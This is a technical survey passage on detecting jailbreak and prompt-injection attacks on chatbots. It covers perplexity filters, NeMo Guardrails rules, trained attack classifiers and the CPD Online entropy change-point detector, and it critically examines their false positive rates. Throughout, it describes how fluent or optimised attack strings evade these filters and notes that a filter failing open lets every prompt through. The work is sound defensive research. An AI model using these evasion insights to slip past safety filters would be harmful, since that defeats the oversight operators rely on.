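A filter can also compare parts of a document with one another. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) splits each text into two chunks and measures the difference between their perplexities. The reasoning is that planted text often varies more in fluency than a genuine document does. An obscure subject would raise the perplexity of both chunks, so much of its effect should cancel. A text that is strange throughout would also have a small difference, so the method also checks the higher of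 the two perplexities. Either check is unlikely to catch a planted document that is fluent throughout.

False positives add up when a chatbot retrieves several documents for each question. If a filter wrongly rejects 1 percent of genuine documents and its errors are independent, a chatbot that retrieves ten genuine documents per question would lose at least one of them on about 9.6 percent of questions. The chatbot may still answer correctly if the remaining documents contain the same information.

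In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) tested ten filters for retrieved documents and found that high scores depended on how the researchers had built the planted documents, which is another reason to be careful with published results. For example, some planted documents repeated the user's question word for word and were therefore easy to recognise. When Kumar and Sahaym removed such a cue, the filters could still rank planted documents as more suspicious than genuine ones, but their decisions at the chosen threshold failed. An AUC can therefore stay high while a deployed filter stops working. They ask researchers to report the false positive rate at the threshold in use.

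### Filters trained on attacks

Other filters are trained to recognize attack strings. In *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) divide a prompt into segments of about a sentence each and use a BERT classifier to predict whether each one belongs to an attack string. They trained the classifier on more than 400,000 such strings, paired with ordinary instructions. The filter deletes the suspicious segments and passes the rest to the chatbot, which can then refuse a harmful request as usual.

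The table shows how often attacks succeeded before and after filtering. An attack counts as successful if any of 20 strings makes the chatbot comply. The two Llama-2 rows use different versions of the program that generates the strings.

| Chatbot | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, original attack | 81.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama-2, updated attack | 93.1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4 | 18.4% | 3.9% |

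According to the paper's summary, the filter reduces attack success to below 4 percent, but this is not true for GPT-3.5. In one failure, the filter left two ordinary words from the attack string in the prompt, and these were enough to make GPT-3.5 answer. Khachaturov and Mullins blame the model's poor safety training. Still, an operator would want a filter to help most with a model that is easy to mislead.

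A classifier trained on attack strings can recognise some that a perplexity threshold would miss. In a test on 50 prompts for GPT-3.5, filtering with such a classifier cut the success rate of two attacks designed to defeat perplexity filters, one from 80 to 18 percent and the other from 78 to 16 percent.

If a filter wrongly deletes an odd sentence from a prompt, the user may still get an answer, but perhaps to a different question. Khachaturov and Mullins measured the effect on ordinary use by running standard benchmarks with and without the filter. Most changes were small, though Llama-3.1's result on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell by 5.1 percent. They acknowledge that unusual wording can cause false alarms and that the filter may miss attacks that don't use a separate string, such as handwritten jailbreaks.

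*Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* also uses perplexity, but to detect individual adversarial tokens from their probability and context. Like the trained filter, this method could show an operator which part of a prompt looks suspicious.

### Perplexity in current software

Developers can still add perplexity filters to their chatbots. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, part of the NeMo Guardrails documentation, describes two rules based on gpt2-large, a larger version of GPT-2. One rule, meant to catch strings like those GCG produces, scores the beginning and end of any prompt longer than 20 words and flags the prompt if either has a perplexity above 1,845.65.

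NVIDIA reports that this rule catches 49 of 50 GCG prompts at a false positive rate of 0.04 percent. But the threshold is the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 prompts, so the rule was guaranteed to catch about 49 of them. It could catch a smaller share of new strings. The false positive rate is more informative, because the threshold did not come from the normal prompts. If one prompt in a thousand were a GCG attack and the rule caught 98 percent of them, about 71 percent of the prompts it flagged would be attacks.

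The other rule works in the opposite direction, treating low perplexity as suspicious. It divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags the prompt if the result is above 89.79. A prompt of length 3,000 with a perplexity of 20 scores 150 and is flagged, while one of the same length with a perplexity of 2,000 scores only 1.5. This suits handwritten jailbreaks, which are often long and fluent. The rule is crude, but including length helps separate jailbreaks from short, simple questions.

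This rule catches 31.19 percent of a mixed set of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 7.44 percent. At one attack per thousand prompts, it would raise about 240 false alarms for every attack it caught. NVIDIA found that many of the false alarms were long instructions of the kind developers write to configure a chatbot. It considers the rule generally safe for simple question answering, where such prompts are rare.

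NVIDIA says both rules are for English only and will raise significantly more false alarms on other languages and on code. When run as a separate service, the check took about 0.1 seconds on a GPU and 2 seconds on a CPU. If that service fails, the library lets every prompt through and returns no error, so a developer who does not monitor the service may believe the filter is still working.

The library also supports a trained detector, NVIDIA's *NemoGuard JailbreakDetect*. It converts each prompt into a list of numbers representing the prompt's meaning, then classifies that list with a set of decision trees. Unlike a perplexity threshold, it can in principle learn to recognise fluent jailbreaks, provided they resemble its training examples.

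Fluent jailbreaks can escape a perplexity threshold. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 test records at any of five thresholds, although 346 were successful jailbreaks. The paper calls this a failure of deployment, not design, because the method's inventors had warned that it would miss human-written prompts. Automated attacks can now produce fluent strings too. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, note that the overall perplexity of these strings can match that of ordinary prompts, though individual windows may still score unusually high.

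## Detecting a change within a fluent prompt

A fluent string added to a prompt can leave its overall perplexity normal, but the string and the request before it come from different sources, so something measurable may change where they meet. Alshaalan and Rodrigues built CPD (change-point detection) Online to look for a lasting shift within the prompt instead of a low overall likelihood.

### Uncertainty and surprise

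Perplexity depends on how surprising each token is once it appears. CPD Online uses next-token entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is just before the token appears:

*H*ᵢ = −Σᵥ *p*(*v* | *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁) × ln *p*(*v* | *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁)

The sum runs over every token *v* in the model's vocabulary, so entropy is the average surprise, weighted by each token's probability. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy and the surprise of each token are both 1.39 nats. If one token has a probability of 97 percent and three others have 1 percent each, the entropy is only 0.17 nats, but each of the unlikely tokens still has a surprise of 4.61 nats.

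*Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy* gives an example where surprisal and entropy probably differ: "A long time ago, in a galaxy somewhat far away". After "galaxy", a language model is likely to assign nearly all its probability to "far", so the entropy there is low but the surprisal of "somewhat" is high. An odd word doesn't affect the entropy at its own position, only the entropies at later positions.

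Alshaalan and Rodrigues's detector measures the model's uncertainty, or entropy, although their lay summary describes the signal as the model's surprise at what it reads. They expect uncertainty to be useful because high entropy gives an attacker more plausible tokens to choose from without making the text less fluent. They observed that both harmless and harmful requests had entropies similar to those of the system prompt, the fixed instructions an operator places before each conversation. The added adversarial strings often kept the entropy higher.

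### The running sum

CPD Online applies a test from industrial quality control, published by E. S. Page in 1954, to the entropies of a single prompt:

1. Compute the entropy at each token of the system prompt. Take the median, then the median distance from it, multiplied by 1.4826 so that it matches the standard deviation for Gaussian data.
2. At each token of the user's prompt, subtract the median from the entropy and divide by this spread. The result is the standardised entropy *Z*.
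3. Add each *Z* to a running sum *W*, and reset the sum to zero whenever it would become negative.
4. Raise an alarm when *W* reaches a threshold *h*.
5. Estimate that the added text starts at the token after the last reset.

In symbols, the sum is

*W*ᵢ = max(0, *W*ᵢ₋₁ + *Z*ᵢ − *k*)

where *k* is an allowance for small rises, set to zero in the main experiments. Here is an example with a threshold of 5:

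| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Z* | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| *W* | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 5.6 |

The alarm comes at the eighth token. The sum was last zero at the second token, so the estimated start of the change is the third. The clear rise begins at the fourth, but the third was already slightly above the baseline.

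Real thresholds are much higher. Alshaalan and Rodrigues's poster about the detector uses a threshold of 43.9 for LLaMA-2-7B. If an added string raises the entropy by an average of one unit per token, it takes about 44 tokens to trigger the alarm. A 20-token string would have to raise the entropy by an average of 2.2 units per token to trigger it. The sum rises abruptly on GCG strings and more gradually on fluent ones.

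Long harmless prompts are a problem when *k* is zero. If the standardised entropies of normal text were independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest value of the sum over *n* tokens would average about 1.25√*n*. That is 12.5 for 100 tokens and 43.9 for about 1,200. If a person's normal writing has slightly higher entropy than the system prompt, say 0.3 units above the baseline, the sum would reach 43.9 after only about 146 tokens without any attack.

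A positive *k* would prevent most of this drift. But Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that raising *k* to 0.5 lowered F1, and lowering it to −0.5 raised F1, on all six chatbots they tested. A *k* of −0.5 adds half a unit to the score for every token, so longer prompts tend to score higher. They matched harmless prompts to attacks by perplexity, not by length, so differences in length may account for some of the gain.

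### The matched benchmark

The benchmark has 1,012 attack prompts from five families: 200 from GCG; 200 from AutoDAN, which writes a string from left to right while trying to keep it readable; 312 from AdvPrompter, a smaller language model trained to write such strings; 100 from BEAST, which uses beam search; and 200 from AutoDAN-HGA, which uses a genetic algorithm.

For each chatbot, Alshaalan and Rodrigues also selected 1,012 benign prompts, half from a multilingual collection of questions and half from a collection of instructions. They sorted the perplexities of the AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and BEAST prompts into 70 ranges and drew benign prompts from those ranges in the same proportions.

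This matching makes whole-prompt perplexity useless by design, so its AUC of about 0.5 does not show how well a perplexity filter would work on ordinary traffic. The benchmark tests what a detector can find without help from overall perplexity.

The table gives the AUC of whole-prompt perplexity, then F1 and AUC for windowed perplexity and CPD Online.

| Chatbot | Whole-prompt perplexity | Best windowed perplexity | CPD Online |
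|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.46 | 0.74 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.74 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.50 | 0.77 / 0.85 | 0.77 / 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.51 | 0.77 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.83 / 0.91 | 0.85 / 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.91 |

Flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.67 here, because half of the prompts are attacks. On LLaMA-2-7B, windowed perplexity is only 0.07 better than flagging everything, and CPD Online is 0.15 better. The windowed scores have a small advantage, because Alshaalan and Rodrigues report the best of five window lengths for each chatbot.

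CPD Online's smaller leads, about 0.03 in F1 on Vicuna-13B and Qwen2.5-7B, are uncertain because its F1 had a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.11 across the five parts of the test.

### Accumulation and the choice of signal

CPD Online differs from windowed perplexity by using entropy instead of surprise and by accumulating evidence instead of looking for one high value. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested these differences separately on LLaMA-2-7B. Each table cell gives F1, then AUC.

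| Method | Surprise | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest single token | 0.734 / 0.783 | 0.699 / 0.706 |
| Running sum | 0.874 / 0.918 | 0.818 / 0.878 |

The whole improvement comes from the running sum, and entropy is a worse signal than surprise. Surprise is a token's negative log-likelihood, so a running sum of it is still a form of density estimation. The best detector in this experiment is therefore closer to perplexity than CPD Online is.

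Alshaalan and Rodrigues say they keep entropy because, unlike surprise, it allows a baseline from the system prompt. Their reason is not entirely convincing, because the model also computes the probability of every token in the system prompt. An operator using the method should probably try both signals.

Accumulation may matter less when the score for each token is good. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses similar tests to find where a language model begins to make things up. Most of its improvement over a simple linear method came from a better score for each token, and about a quarter came from accumulation.

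Corll (2026), in *Amplify, Don't Create*, applied the same kind of sum to an AI agent's messages and tool outputs, to catch malicious instructions spread thinly over many steps. In attacks that sent a code repository to an outsider, the planted instructions tended to raise the sum more than harmless insertions did, with an AUC of 0.708, though from only four attacks and six harmless cases. On a wider range of actions the AUC was 0.167, because the underlying detector gave attacks and harmless actions much the same scores. A sum can enlarge a small difference but can't create one, so CPD Online would miss a fluent string whose entropies match the system prompt's, however long it was.

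### Labelling each token

*Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, from 2023, also combines evidence from neighbouring tokens, but it requires much stranger text. It assumes that every printable token is equally likely in an attack string. Considered alone, a token then looks adversarial if its surprise exceeds

ln *V* + μ

where *V* is the number of printable tokens and μ is an adjustable setting. With 50,000 tokens and the default μ of −1, the limit is 9.8 nats.

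The method also adds a penalty λ, 20 by default, to a labelling's score each time the label changes between normal and adversarial along the text. It then chooses the labelling with the lowest score. A rare name in the middle of a sentence might have a surprise of 15 nats, which exceeds the limit by 5.2. Labelling it adversarial would require two label changes and add 40 in penalties, so the method labels it normal. Ten such tokens in a row exceed the limit by a total of 52, which is more than 40, so the method labels them adversarial.

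A second version gives each token a probability of being adversarial. It also gives a probability that the whole prompt is free of adversarial text, which was 9.8 × 10⁻²⁸ for one GCG prompt.

With the smallest GPT-2, both versions correctly classified all 107 GCG prompts and all 107 plain requests. They found 98 percent of the adversarial tokens, and about 90 percent of the tokens they flagged were adversarial. No false alarms in 107 plain requests is still compatible with a false positive rate of almost 3 percent. These requests are also much more uniform than what people type into chatbots.

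This method misses fluent strings. A string that averages 4 nats per token is, on average, 5.8 nats per token below the limit, so a longer string looks even more normal. CPD Online can detect smaller rises in nats per token because it compares the text with the system prompt instead of with random typing. Neither method needs a network trained to spot replaced words, which RTD-Guard uses to locate altered words in text given to a classifier.

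### Where the alarms fall

On LLaMA-2-7B, 79.6 percent of CPD Online's alarms fell inside the added text, compared with 17 to 46 percent for windowed perplexity, depending on the window length. The rest of CPD Online's alarms were on benign prompts, and none came before the added text.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues make this difference look larger by putting windows that overlap the start of the added text in a separate category, although these windows still show roughly where the text begins. Including them raises windowed perplexity's share to between 55 and 66 percent. CPD Online also has little chance to raise an alarm too early, because a 15-token request would have to average 2.9 units above the baseline to reach 43.9.

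The 79.6 percent figure also describes where the detector raises an alarm, not how accurately it estimates where the added text starts. The paper does not report the distance between the estimated and true starts, which an operator would need to know before deleting the added text and keeping the request.

These figures also allow an estimate of the false positive rate. Because every alarm on an attack fell inside the added text, 79.6 percent is also the precision. With an F1 of 0.82, that precision implies that CPD Online caught about 84 percent of the attacks and flagged about 22 percent of the benign prompts. The same calculation for the best windowed score gives 83 and 42 percent. CPD Online raised about half as many false alarms at nearly the same detection rate.

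Even so, 22 percent is far too high for a filter that blocks prompts by itself. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, the filter would raise more than 250 false alarms for every attack it caught. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the published results do not include CPD Online's detection rate at a false positive rate of 1 percent or less.

### Unfamiliar attacks and unusual prompts

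Like perplexity filters, CPD Online needs no training on attacks, but Alshaalan and Rodrigues used attacks to choose its threshold. To see how it handles unfamiliar attacks, they left out one attack family at a time, set the threshold on the others and tested on the one left out.

CPD Online lost its lead when *k* was zero. Its mean F1 across the five families and six chatbots was 0.47, against 0.48 for windowed perplexity with the best window for each test. When *k* was −0.5, CPD Online led by 0.51 to 0.48. The statement in the paper's conclusion that the results on unseen families follow the same trend as the main ones is true only for *k* at −0.5.

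The F1 scores are low mostly because these tests contain 1,012 benign prompts and only 100 to 312 attacks. A detector that catches 84 percent of 200 attacks and flags 22 percent of 1,012 benign prompts has an F1 of 0.57. AUC, which does not depend on the ratio of attacks to benign prompts, was about the same for the two detectors.

In another experiment, on a separate set of 724 attacks, Alshaalan and Rodrigues used increasingly strange benign prompts, with perplexities first like those of the fluent attacks, then two and three times as high. CPD Online's false positive rate fell from 29 to 20 and then 18 percent, and it still caught 83 or 84 percent of the attacks. The false positive rate of windowed perplexity, with 15-token windows, rose from 37 to 49 and then 99 percent. The researchers explain that strange but harmless prompts can have steady entropies.

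However, they chose a new threshold at each level, which an operator could not do for every change in traffic. They also left out Swahili and Finnish because the way the model splits words in these languages produced extreme values. People who write in those languages might well set off more false alarms.

None of the attacks was designed to evade CPD Online, although some of the GCG strings were optimised to evade LLaMA Guard, a separate safety classifier. Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that attackers may look for strings that keep the entropy steady. Several attack programs already penalise high perplexity and could probably penalise a rise in entropy too. Perplexity filters also looked robust until Boreiko and colleagues tested stronger attacks.

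### A gate for a safety classifier

CPD Online may be more useful for deciding which prompts need further checking. LLaMA Guard, a language model trained to judge whether a prompt is unsafe, took about half a second per prompt on a data-centre GPU. CPD Online adds almost no computation because it uses token probabilities the chatbot already produces. An operator can run CPD Online on every prompt and call LLaMA Guard only when its running sum is high enough.

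Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this on 17,297 prompts, of which 724 (4.2 percent) were attacks. At the threshold with the highest F1, the gate saved 22.3 percent of the calls to the first version of LLaMA Guard and 16.7 percent of those to the second. At the highest threshold that kept F1 the same to two decimal places, it saved 42.2 and 33.8 percent. The best windowed gates saved 18.2 and 13.5 percent.

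F1 can stay the same even when a detector catches fewer attacks. With the gate at the setting that saves more computation, the first version of LLaMA Guard caught 82 percent of the attacks instead of 85 percent, or about 20 fewer. Its precision rose from 77 to 81 percent, which offset the loss in F1. A gate can never catch an attack that the classifier alone would miss, but it can reduce computation and false alarms.

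The gate also had to be very permissive, sending at least 56 percent of the benign prompts to LLaMA Guard even when it saved 42.2 percent of the calls.

A more serious problem is that every attack in the test had an added string. A handwritten jailbreak may cause no lasting rise in entropy and so never reach LLaMA Guard, which might have recognised it from its meaning. An operator who expects such attacks would have to send every prompt to the classifier, and would then save no classifier calls.

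### Prompts with no starting point

An attacker can also rewrite the whole request, for instance as a persuasive appeal, in which case the adversarial text doesn't start partway through the prompt. The sum could still rise if the entropy were high from the first token, because the baseline comes from the system prompt. But a harmless prompt in an unusual style could also raise the sum.

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, looked for a gradual trend across the prompt instead of a sudden change. They converted the internal state of several layers into token predictions and measured whether the entropy of those predictions tended to rise or fall through the prompt. About two thirds of the way through the network, the strength of this trend separated harmful requests from benign ones with a mean AUC of 0.75 to 0.80 on three models. On Gemma, the AUC fell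 to 0.458 at the final layer, whose predictions CPD Online uses.

During harmful requests, entropy tended to fall on Llama and Qwen but rise on Gemma. CPD Online responds only to rises. When Nikolenko and colleagues used benign prompts written to resemble harmful ones, the AUC dropped to between 0.32 and 0.42. They conclude that the entropy trend reflects how a prompt is constructed, not whether it is harmful.

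Alshaalan and Rodrigues leave two other cases to future work: adversarial text placed before the request, and instructions hidden in documents that a chatbot retrieves. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) proposes using a running sum of GPT-2 perplexities to find where a hidden instruction begins, but the method had not yet been built.

Other methods use trained detectors to find hidden instructions. *PromptLocate* (2025) splits a document into segments and looks for segments that contain instructions. Its tests included eight attacks designed to evade it; CPD Online has not been tested this way. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) classifies each token and deletes the ones that seem to belong to an injected instruction, so the chatbot can still use the rest of the document.

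A defence can also respond gradually instead of raising an alarm. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how widely the chatbot spreads its attention over earlier tokens while it writes an answer. The baseline is the spread at the end of the user's prompt, so the prompt itself need not contain a change. The drift from this baseline determines how strongly the defence weakens, or even reverses, one layer's contribution to the answer. Dang and colleagues do not treat drift as proof of an attack, because harmless answers can drift too.
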